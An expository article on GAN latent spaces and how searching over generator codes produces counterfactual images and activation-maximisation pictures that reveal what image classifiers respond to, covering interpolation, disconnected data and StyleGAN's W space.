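# The latent space of GANs and its use in showing what image classifiers have learned

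## What is a GAN's latent space, and how can it explain a classifier?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce new images resembling those in a training set. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The list is called the latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Codes that lie close together usually give similar pictures, and moving a code in certain directions changes one recognisable feature, such as the age of a face or the shape of an ear.

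Unlike the generator, an image classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "diseased leaf". Classifiers can be very accurate, but they calculate each label using millions of numbers, and reading those numbers does not show which features of the picture determined the label. Since about 2016, researchers have investigated this by feeding the generator's pictures to the classifier, varying the latent code and recording how the classifier's output changes. Each change to the code produces a new picture, so a person can see what the classifier responds to.

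### The generator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training a generator G against a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a real training image and not one of G's. They likened G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police, each forcing the other to improve. The whole game fits in one formula:

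$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here z is a latent code, G(z) is the image it produces, and 𝔼 means an average over many draws. The first term is large when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is large when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. The codes come from a fixed distribution p_z, usually a Gaussian in which each number is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero.

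In practice the two networks take turns, one small update each. Early in training, G's pictures are so crude that D rejects them with near certainty, so the second term is nearly flat and gives G almost no signal about how to improve. To avoid this, Goodfellow and colleagues had G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. They proved that with unlimited capacity the game has a single optimum, at which the generated images have exactly the distribution of the real ones and D can do no better than output ½ everywhere. Real networks don't have that guarantee. A generator can collapse, for example, and map many different codes to the same picture. A collapsed generator is poorly suited to explaining a classifier because it cannot produce most of what the classifier distinguishes.

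The formula doesn't assign a meaning to any number in z, but in the 2014 experiments, one handwritten digit gradually changed into another along a straight line between two codes. Later generators such as StyleGAN also map the random input to intermediate spaces, where directions tend to be more orderly.

### The classifier

CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet used in many early experiments, is a typical classifier. It has eight layers and was trained on about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each layer consists of units, which each combine outputs of the previous layer into a single number, called an activation, and pass it on. Units in the early layers tend to respond to corners and textures, while units in later layers tend to respond to whole objects such as faces or chairs.

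The penultimate layer, the last one before the output, condenses the picture into a vector h. From h the final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\ell_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c=\frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

Each of CaffeNet's 1,000 classes c has its own weights w_c and constant b_c. The probability of "lizard" can rise because the picture looks more like a lizard, or only because the logits of other classes have dropped. Explanation methods therefore often use logits instead of probabilities.

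### Counterfactual images

The explanations discussed here are counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the facts, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the outcome. They come from law and philosophy as much as from computer science. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to explain automated decisions in a way people could use, without describing how the algorithm works internally. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They thought that offering several different changes would often help more than offering only the smallest.

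A photograph has no entry for income, so a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier has to change something else. *Explaining in Style* (2021), the Google paper that presented the StylEx system, gives the example of a cat picture for which the classifier's probability of "cat" would have been 10% lower if the pupils had been larger. A counterfactual image shows the cat altered enough for the classifier to assign it to another class, such as "dog". *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) describes such images as minimally edited and realistic, and *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and Kristoffersen, 2026) adds that the edit should preserve whatever is irrelevant to the decision. An arbitrary photograph of a dog would also be labelled "dog", but it differs from the cat picture in many ways at once, so it doesn't show which differences matter to the classifier.

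Heatmaps are an older and more common kind of visual explanation. They colour the regions of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's output. A heatmap over a cat's eyes doesn't show whether their size, colour or shape mattered, or how they would have to look for the output to change. Heatmaps also work poorly for properties that have no single location. A counterfactual image shows how the picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

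Telling counterfactual images apart from adversarial examples is harder, because one formula produces both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\, d'(f(x'),y_{\text{des}})$$

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, f the classifier and y_des the label one wants to obtain. The distance d measures how much the image has changed, d′ measures how far the output still is from the wanted label, and λ sets the balance between them. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered in ways people do not notice, so that the classifier errs. Such a change can turn a lion into a "library", a case that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, recount from earlier work. As a solution to the formula it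 is perfect, and as an explanation it is close to useless.

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by two properties. The first is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual only needs to receive a different label. For example, altering the lower-left stroke of a handwritten 6 turns it into something a person would also read as a 5. Scattering dots around a 0 also makes a classifier output "5", but the digit is still plainly a 0. The second is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be further away. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that the two procedures are formally equivalent and argue that they differ in the meaning of the change.

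For pictures, meaning seems a better dividing line than misclassification. In tests of StylEx, every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the edit that most affected a classifier of perceived age. Glasses do not alter anyone's age, so if the edit changes the label to a wrong one, the picture meets Freiesleben's condition of misclassification. It is still a very good explanation, because anyone can see what changed and ask whether the classifier ought to depend on it. A rule that admitted only correctly relabelled images would exclude the pictures that reveal when a classifier relies on features it shouldn't.

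Much then depends on the distance d. Adding up differences between pixels is a poor choice: blurring a photograph changes it greatly to the eye and only a little in pixel terms. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the usual replacement, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations:

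$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

The ŷ are the rescaled activations of layer l at position (h, w), H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and the weights w_l set how much each channel counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements, drawn from a set of 484,000, in which people picked the distorted patch that looked closer to an original. Even before the fitting, network features agreed with people's choices 67 to 69% of the time. The older formulas agreed about 63% of the time, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

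### Searching over codes instead of pixels

Even with a better distance, the formula has a deeper problem, because x′ can be any possible image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and hardly any combination of their values looks like a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues showed what an unconstrained search finds by starting from noise or simple patterns and using an evolutionary algorithm to mutate the images, keeping whichever scored highest for a class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that looked like static but that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Evolving individual pixels worked less well for ImageNet classes, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Evolving regular patterns instead raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000. Gradient ascent, which changes every pixel in whichever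 direction raises the classifier's output, also reached 99.99%, and the images were again mostly unrecognisable.

Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between classes. The region on the "starfish" side of the boundary can be vastly larger than the region that real starfish photographs occupy, and nothing keeps a search for higher confidence near those photographs. The images did contain traces of their classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. But people could usually spot these traces only after learning the label.

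The remedy is to let the search move only among images that a generator can draw. One replaces x′ in the formula with G(z), keeps the parameters of both networks fixed, and changes nothing except the code. The search then runs in a loop:

1. Choose a starting code z and compute the picture G(z).
2. Feed the picture to the classifier and read the output of interest, f_c(G(z)), which may be the logit of a class or the activation of a single unit.
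3. Calculate how a small change to each number in z would change that output.
4. Move z a small step in the favourable direction, and repeat.

The third step is possible because neural networks are differentiable in their inputs as well as in their parameters, a property that the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs makes part of the definition of the framework. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z f_c(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f_c(x)\Big|_{x=G(z)}$$

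The right-hand factor gives the change in each pixel that would raise the classifier's output. The Jacobian J_G, which describes how every pixel responds to each number in the code z, converts this into a change in the code. This removes any pixel change that no small change in z can produce, which eliminates most of the noise. Some methods instead shift the code along a known direction and record the logit at each step, without using the gradient.

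Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, applied the loop to CaffeNet, using a generator whose codes were a classifier's activations instead of random noise. Earlier researchers had tried to constrain pixel search with hand-written rules, such as penalties on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The generator replaced those rules and produced pictures that looked almost real. Codes far outside the ordinary range still gave worse pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on the length of the code and clipped each number in it to a range measured on real images.

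The generator has its own limits, called its prior, which come from its training data and not from the classifier. When the StylEx team trained a generator on retinal photographs without involving the classifier, it produced only healthy eyes, so no search over its codes could have shown what the classifier took for disease. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a counterfactual may reflect the classifier's boundary, the generator's prior or an accident of the search, and that the picture alone is not enough to tell which. One solution is to retrain the generator for each classifier, which *LeapFactual* (2025) describes as resource-intensive and complex. He and Gori instead drop the classifier and use StyleGAN2 to swap the features that separate two sets of images. They say they want to avoid the classifier's biases, but someone who wants to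 find those biases needs to include the classifier.

Researchers commonly check the realism of the generated pictures with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), due to Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and compared the mean m and covariance C of its last pooling layer's activations across the two sets:

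$$\text{FID}=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript w marks the real images, and a lower score means a closer match to them. Neither FID nor LPIPS uses the classifier under study, so a set of images can score well on both and still misrepresent how that classifier decides.

Researchers use this search in two main ways. Activation maximisation starts from an arbitrary code and adjusts it until a chosen unit in the classifier responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image shows what the unit responds to. A counterfactual search starts from the code of a particular image and adjusts it only enough to change the classifier's label. Comparing the original and final images shows what would change the decision. If the original is a real photograph, researchers must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion.

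## Why do nearby latent codes give similar images?

Activation maximisation and counterfactual search both move a latent code in small steps, and both rely on the image changing gradually as the code does. The generator's architecture causes this gradual change, so it occurs even in an untrained generator.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) presented a simple example, DCGAN (deep convolutional GAN). Its generator turns a code of 100 numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A matrix multiplication first spreads the code over a small grid with many channels. Four convolutional layers then enlarge the grid by computing weighted sums of neighbouring values. Between layers, one function rescales and shifts the values and another replaces negative numbers with zero. A final function squeezes every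 pixel into the range from −1 to 1.

Each of these operations is continuous, which means that its output changes as little as one likes if its input changes little enough. A chain of continuous functions is continuous too. To keep the picture within some small distance ε of the original, the last layer needs its input to stay within some distance of its old value. That sets a limit for the layer before, and so on back to the code. For every ε there is therefore a distance δ such that

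$$\|z-z'\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|G(z)-G(z')\|<\varepsilon$$

This argument does not depend on the values of the weights. A generator with random weights produces meaningless patterns, but they also change gradually as the latent code changes. The classifier is a similar chain of layers, so its logits change gradually along any path of codes, and the label switches when a different logit becomes the largest.

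Continuity doesn't limit how fast the image changes, because δ can be extremely small. The usual measure of this speed is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ holds for all pairs of codes. Each layer can stretch a difference by some factor, and the factors multiply, so five layers that each stretch it by up to 10 could together stretch it by up to 100,000.

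Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the image changes in a meaningful way. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), who introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, noted that a feature missing from both endpoints can appear halfway between them. For example, the path between two faces without glasses might pass through a face with glasses. They proposed perceptual path length to measure how much the image changes along such a path.

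### DCGAN's walks through latent space

In 2015, Radford and colleagues used smooth transitions between images as evidence that a generator had not simply memorised its training pictures. They trained DCGAN on a little over 3 million photographs of bedrooms, chose nine random codes and generated pictures along the path from each code to the next. They reasoned that sharp transitions would be a sign of memorising, while objects appearing and disappearing would show that the generator had learned something relevant about bedrooms. Every picture along the path could pass for a bedroom. In one sequence a room without a window slowly gained a giant one, and in another what looked like a television turned into a window.

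The smoothness is weak evidence against memorisation, since any continuous generator has some of it. The plausibility of the images in between is better evidence, because no property of the architecture ensures it. However, Radford and colleagues showed this in only one figure, and they did not search the training set for close matches, reasoning that small shifts of an image easily fool such searches. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) later argued without using pictures that a single continuous generator cannot output a finite set of separate images and nothing else. They note that this rules out only exact memorisation, and that a generator could still overfit.

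### Straight lines and arcs

White (2016) pointed out in *Sampling Generative Networks* that the straight line between two codes, (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁ with t running from 0 to 1, is often a bad route because the codes in the middle are too short.

If a code consists of 512 independent standard Gaussian numbers, its squared length is the sum of 512 squares that each average 1, so its length is close to √512 ≈ 22.6. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32, which corresponds to about 0.7 for the length. Nearly all codes therefore lie in a thin shell, with lengths between about 20.5 and 24.7.

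At the midpoint of a straight line between two random codes, each number is the average of two independent draws, so its variance is ½ instead of 1. The squared length then averages 256, which makes the length about 16, more than nine standard deviations below the typical length. Although a Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, in 512 dimensions the region near the centre has so little volume that random draws almost never land there, and the generator gets almost no training on such codes. The effect grows with the number of dimensions. In White's example of 100 dimensions, the length drops from 10 to 7, a little over four standard deviations.

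In *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) tested straight lines between latent codes in GANs trained on faces. They called the images from the middle of the lines "garbage", and the discriminator's output fell sharply near the midpoint. They had chosen endpoints on opposite sides of the centre of the latent space, so the lines passed through it, which is a harsher test than interpolating between two random codes. Straight lines worked well when the latent space had few dimensions.

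White's remedy was spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a line:

$$\text{slerp}(z_0,z_1;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

Here θ is the angle between the two codes. In 512 dimensions, two random codes are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. At the midpoint, the formula gives the straight-line midpoint divided by cos(θ/2) ≈ 0.71, which brings its length from 16 back up to 22.6. Karras and colleagues interpolate this way in StyleGAN's input space Z, where they normalise the codes, and use straight lines in its intermediate space W, where they don't.

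An arc keeps the code typical, but Kilcher and colleagues found that their arcs passed through realistic faces that often had little to do with either endpoint. Arcs are also unstable between nearly opposite codes, where a slight change in one endpoint can make the path go around the other side. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026), which uses the same formula in a newer kind of generator, picks an arbitrary arc in that case as a safeguard, since random vectors are rarely so far apart. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the formula assumes Gaussian endpoints. Noised photographs meet that assumption only when the noise is strong, yet the formula typically works better with moderate noise.

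Kilcher and colleagues preferred to change the distribution of the codes so that many were short and the generator was trained near the centre. Straight lines between codes then gave smooth transitions between images, and the midpoints tended to give ordinary-looking faces seen from the front.

A search that follows a classifier's gradient can leave the shell where most Gaussian codes lie, just as a straight line between two codes does. It therefore makes sense to keep the length of a Gaussian code near its typical value. A penalty that favours short codes, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used for codes made of activations, would pull a Gaussian code towards the centre.

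### Why some pictures must fall between clusters

Khayatkhoei and colleagues ask whether one can turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a cat without passing through a picture that is neither. If not, real pictures form a disconnected set, with gaps between its parts. The space of Gaussian codes is connected, because a line joins any two codes, and a continuous generator maps a connected set to a connected set. A generator that produces both birds and cats must therefore also produce images in the gap between them.

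A one-dimensional example shows how much. Suppose that the data are single numbers, half of them within 0.1 of −1 and half within 0.1 of +1, and that the code is one Gaussian number. To reach both clusters, G has to cross the gap from −0.9 to +0.9, a distance of 1.8. If its slope never exceeds 10, the crossing takes up a stretch of codes at least 1.8/10 = 0.18 wide. To give both clusters equal shares, the stretch has to be centred on 0, where codes are most common. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the Gaussian, the share of samples in the gap is at least

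$$P(|z|<0.09)=2\Phi(0.09)-1\approx 0.07$$

About 7% of the samples thus belong to neither cluster. A slope limit of 100 would reduce this to 0.7%, but no finite limit would reduce it to zero. The generator could also cross the gap where codes are rare, say between z = 2 and z = 2.18. Only 0.8% of samples would then fall in the gap, but the upper cluster would receive 1.5% of the samples instead of half. Khayatkhoei and colleagues describe the same trade-off for images: a generator can produce samples in the gaps or neglect some clusters.

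More dimensions don't help. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a bound on precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the range of the real data. For two equal clusters at distance D and a generator that samples both equally, the precision α satisfies

$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,e^{-\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\right)^2/2}\le 1$$

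With D = 1.8 and L = 10 this gives α ≤ 0.928, so 1 − α is at least about 7%, as before. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that a flat cut has the smallest boundary of all ways to divide a Gaussian into two parts of given shares. A flat cut depends on only one direction in latent space, so extra directions cannot lower this 7% minimum.

Removing the limit on the slope doesn't remove the problem. Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2020), in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data*, proved that a continuous generator always has some probability of drawing outside disconnected data, however steep it is. If the gap is merely very sparsely populated, an exact match is possible, but it takes an enormous slope. Suppose that the two clusters at ±1 are narrow bell curves with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022)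 showed in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that any Lipschitz generator that reproduces them exactly has a constant of at least

$$L\ge \sigma\, e^{\|m_2-m_1\|^2/(8\sigma^2)}=0.1\,e^{50}\approx 5\times10^{20}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the centres. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, extended the analysis to generators whose slope has no upper limit at all. They proved that the codes that land in the gap must have a large average slope, and that the required steepness grows as the gap empties. A very steep generator also magnifies rounding errors in the code. In practice, then, one should expect some samples in the gap or a neglected cluster.

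Salmona and colleagues saw the trade-off when they trained GANs on data from two separate bell curves. With a common stabilising technique that caps the generator's slope at 1, the generator produced samples mostly from one curve. With looser limits, it began to produce samples from both but became more prone to collapse.

More classes mean more borders, and precision falls further. In a synthetic test by Tanielian and colleagues, precision fell close to zero with 25 widely separated clusters. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) derives the best arrangement of classes from a recent theorem about dividing a Gaussian space with the least boundary. If there are at most d + 1 equally common and roughly equidistant classes, where d is the number of latent dimensions, each class should occupy a flat-sided cone with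 its tip at the centre.

If trained GANs come close to this arrangement, a straight line between two codes of the same class should stay within the class. Issenhuth and colleagues checked this with a separate classifier. The class stayed the same in 98.7% of cases for handwritten digits, 75 to 84% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and only about 40% for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The classifiers were right only 80% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, so their errors may account for part of the decline.

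### Remedies

One remedy is to use several generators, so that each can cover its own cluster. Khayatkhoei and colleagues push the generators to specialise by adding a network that predicts which generator produced an image. They also learn how often to use each generator, because fixed equal shares cause trouble when the number of generators doesn't match the number of clusters. Luzi and colleagues train one GAN per labelled class and let the GANs share some parameters. On CIFAR-10 this beat a single GAN, even with fewer parameters in total.

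DeliGAN, an earlier system, uses a single generator and draws its codes from a mixture of several Gaussians. Luzi and colleagues object that this forces each region of codes to be a sphere or an ellipsoid, even if the data would need a different shape.

Tanielian and colleagues leave the trained generator alone and discard the codes where it is steepest, since those are likely to lie in the crossings. To estimate the steepness, they add a little random noise to a code about ten times and measure how much the picture changes on average. Among handwritten digits, the steepest codes gave shapes that looked like both a 0 and a 6. They compared the remedies on the digits, where recall is the share of real images that the generator can approximate:

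| Method | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GAN | 91.2% | 93.7% | 24.3 |
| Discarding the steepest 20% of codes | 93.3% | 91.8% | 33.1 |
| Mixture of Gaussians (DeliGAN) | 89.0% | 93.6% | 31.7 |
| Several generators (Khayatkhoei and colleagues) | 93.4% | 92.3% | 16.8 |

The best gains in precision are about two percentage points, and both methods that achieve them lose some recall. FID scores are better with several generators and worse when codes are discarded. Tanielian and colleagues think FID is a poor measure here, because it summarises each set of images as a single bell-shaped distribution and so misses separate clusters.

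### Pictures between two classes

Whether the images between two classes are artefacts depends on whether there is a gap between the classes in the real data. Luzi and colleagues argue that there is one between badgers and zebras, since no badger looks like a zebra, while some handwritten 1s and 7s are hard to tell apart. Salmona and colleagues consider it an open problem whether natural images in general form separate clusters, and suggest that GANs may do well on faces because faces don't form them. A walk through latent space from a young face to an old one can pass through faces that could exist, but an animal halfway between a badger and a zebra may appear only because the generator is continuous, so a classifier's output on it is harder to interpret.

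Latent distances are also misleading in the gap, because the generator is steep there and a short step can change the image a great deal. A counterfactual may look very different from the original even when their codes are close, so it is safer to measure the change between the images themselves, for example with LPIPS.

Methods that give cleaner samples can hinder a counterfactual search. Discarding steep codes, where a small change in the code changes the image a lot, removes the region between classes that the search has to cross. Using a separate generator for each class leaves no continuous path of codes from one class to the other.

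## Why do directions in the latent space come to carry meaning?

In trained GANs, moving along some straight paths through latent space makes a face older or turns the head. The GAN objective has no term for such meaningful directions. Its value depends on how often the generator produces each image, not on where in latent space that image lies, so a generator could satisfy it perfectly even if no straight path changed the image in a way a person could name.

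In DCGAN, Radford and colleagues found an early sign that directions in the latent space carry meaning. They borrowed the idea from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, where "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a vector closest to "Queen". They took the codes of generated smiling women, subtracted those of women with neutral expressions and added those of men with neutral expressions, which gave smiling men. The results were unstable with one face per concept but consistent when they averaged the codes of three. Averaging probably helps because the three faces share the smile and little else, so their other differences partly cancel. The same sums on pixels produced a noisy overlap because the faces did not line up. Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and right, and adding multiples of it to random codes reliably turned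 the heads.

They showed only a few examples and did not report how often the arithmetic failed. *PolyGandr* (2026), a system for steering image generators, still uses such arithmetic as a fast approximation, but its accuracy varies with the model and the region of latent space.

### From Z to W to styles

In DCGAN the code enters the network once, at the first layer. StyleGAN, the generator by Karras and colleagues, handles it differently:

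1. A mapping network f of eight fully connected layers turns the random code z, a list of 512 numbers, into another list of 512 numbers, w. The space of all z is Z, and the space of all w is W.
2. The rest of the generator, the synthesis network g, has 18 layers. For each of them, a learned matrix multiplication plus a constant turns w into styles, which are one scale and one shift for every channel of that layer.
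3. Each layer rescales its channels to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the styles:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i,y)=y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is the i-th channel, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all positions in the image, y_{s,i} is its scale and y_{b,i} is its shift. The synthesis network starts from the same learned grid of numbers for every image, so images differ only through the styles and the random noise that each layer also receives. The noise affects details such as the placement of individual hairs. StyleGAN2, the next version, drops the shifts. Its scales for all channels together form a third space, called StyleSpace or S.

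The rescaling in the third step erases the effect of the previous layer's scales, so each set of styles controls only one convolution. Karras and colleagues showed that different layers therefore control different features by taking some styles from one face and the rest from another. Layers working at 4 to 8 pixels carried over pose, face shape and glasses, those at 16 to 32 pixels carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers mainly carried over colours. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) measured a similar division in a StyleGAN trained on images with known properties, with geometry and lighting in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, artistic style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15.

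The architecture thus separates coarse properties from fine ones, but this separation does not explain how two properties of similar scale, such as pose and face shape, come to have separate directions.

### How W can be straighter than Z

Karras and colleagues argue that gaps in the training data can prevent a direction in Z from having the same effect everywhere. Suppose that portraits vary in masculinity and hair length, and that the training set contains no long-haired men. If one direction in Z controlled masculinity and a perpendicular one controlled hair length, a quarter of all Gaussian codes would produce long-haired men. The discriminator would easily classify those images as generated, because the training set has none like them. The generator therefore has to warp its mapping so that no code produces a long-haired man, and a direction that lengthens hair in one part of Z does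 something else in another.

W doesn't have this problem because its distribution is not fixed in advance. The mapping network determines where codes land, so it can leave the corner empty and keep both directions straight. Karras and colleagues conjecture that training pushes it that way, since realistic images should be easier to produce from separated attributes, and they support this with measurements.

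Combinations of features missing from the training data are a hazard for a counterfactual search. If the data include no long-haired men, lengthening a man's hair in W could lead to codes that the mapping network never produces and the synthesis network was never trained on.

To measure how straight a latent space is, they defined two quantities. Perceptual path length is the average rate at which the image changes along a path between two random codes. For W it is

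$$l_W=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\Big(g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1),f(z_2);t)),\;g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1),f(z_2);t+\epsilon))\Big)\right]$$

where lerp is the point a fraction t of the way along a straight line, t is random, ε is 10⁻⁴ and d is the perceptual distance between the two images. Because d grows with the square of the step, they divide by ε². They averaged over 100,000 samples and cropped the images to the face.

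Linear separability measures whether a flat cut through the latent space can separate images with an attribute from images without it. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images and labelled them with 40 classifiers, one for each attribute in a collection of celebrity portraits. For each attribute they kept the half that the classifier was most confident about and fitted a linear boundary to the codes. They then computed the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about the classifier's label Y once one knows the side X of the boundary. The score is

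$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i\mid X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1. These are the results on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Path length at endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
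| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, no noise | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based with noise | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |

The perceptual path length in StyleGAN's W is less than half that in a traditional generator's Z. The separability scores are 10.78 for Z and 3.54 for W, which correspond to an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.06 and 0.03 nats per attribute, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Both spaces are therefore fairly separable, and W is clearly better.

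The traditional generator with a mapping network is the best test of the argument. Adding the mapping network makes Z much worse than before and gives a better W, as one would expect if the mapping network takes over the bending. Scores for W are lower at the endpoints than along the full path. Karras and colleagues expected this because a straight line between two codes in W can cross regions where no code lands.

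The path lengths need some caution, though. Without noise inputs, StyleGAN's W has a longer path than the traditional Z, so much of the reported improvement in path length depends on noise. Noise hardly affects separability. The path is probably longer without noise because the generator must then derive random details from the code, so a small step rearranges them. Perceptual path length would then include changes that have nothing to do with entangled attributes. Path length also rose slowly late in training while FID continued to improve, so the space became somewhat more entangled as the images got better.

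The choice between Z and W may matter less for a search guided by gradients. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) found no significant difference between the two spaces in image quality or in how well the edits preserved a person's identity, although the search converged faster in W. A gradient-guided search recalculates its direction at every step, so it can follow a curved path that a fixed direction would depart from.

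### Path length regularisation

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found in the StyleGAN2 paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, that images from regions with short path lengths tend to look better. Two generators of cat pictures had the same FID, 8.53, but the one with a path length of 387 drew cat-shaped objects more often than the one with 924. They hypothesise that the discriminator penalises broken images and the generator responds by stretching the regions of latent space that give good ones, which would squeeze the bad images into small regions where the picture changes rapidly.

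Simply minimising path length would push the generator towards producing the same picture everywhere. They instead added a penalty that encourages a step of fixed size in W to change the image by a fixed amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\|J_w^{\top}y\|_2-a\right)^2$$

J_w is the Jacobian of the synthesis network g at w, y is an image of random Gaussian pixels, and a is a running average of the length ‖J_wᵀy‖. Calculating the whole Jacobian would take a lot of computation, but J_wᵀy equals the gradient of g(w)·y with respect to w, which backpropagation can compute directly.

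In many dimensions, random Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, so the penalty is smallest when J_w stretches every direction equally. Its singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, are then all the same. If this held everywhere, the generator would preserve the length of every path, and a straight line in W would give the shortest route between two images within the set of images the generator can produce.

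StyleGAN2 comes closer to this but does not reach it. On FFHQ, adding the path length penalty reduced path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and left FID almost unchanged. On car photographs, it reduced path length from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. These lengths cover the whole image, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. The penalty also made inversion easier. It treats all directions alike, so it makes W more regular but does not favour directions that mean something to people.

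### Why a few directions dominate

Even with such a penalty, directions differ enormously in how much they change the image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured this with the metric tensor, a matrix H(z) that gives the squared perceptual distance produced by a small step δ:

$$d^2(z,z+\delta)\approx\delta^{\top}H(z)\,\delta,\qquad H(z)=J^{\top}J$$

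J is the Jacobian of the map from the latent code, through the image, to the activations that LPIPS compares. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue is the squared speed at which the image changes along its direction. If one eigenvalue is a million times larger than another, the image changes a thousand times faster along the first direction than along the second.

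Wang and Ponce calculated H at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of several GANs, from DCGAN to StyleGAN2. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet, 10 of the 256 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues. In a StyleGAN trained on faces, reaching 99% took 12 of 512 directions in Z and 124 of 512 in W. The mapping network therefore produces much of the unevenness, and the step from W to the image is more even.

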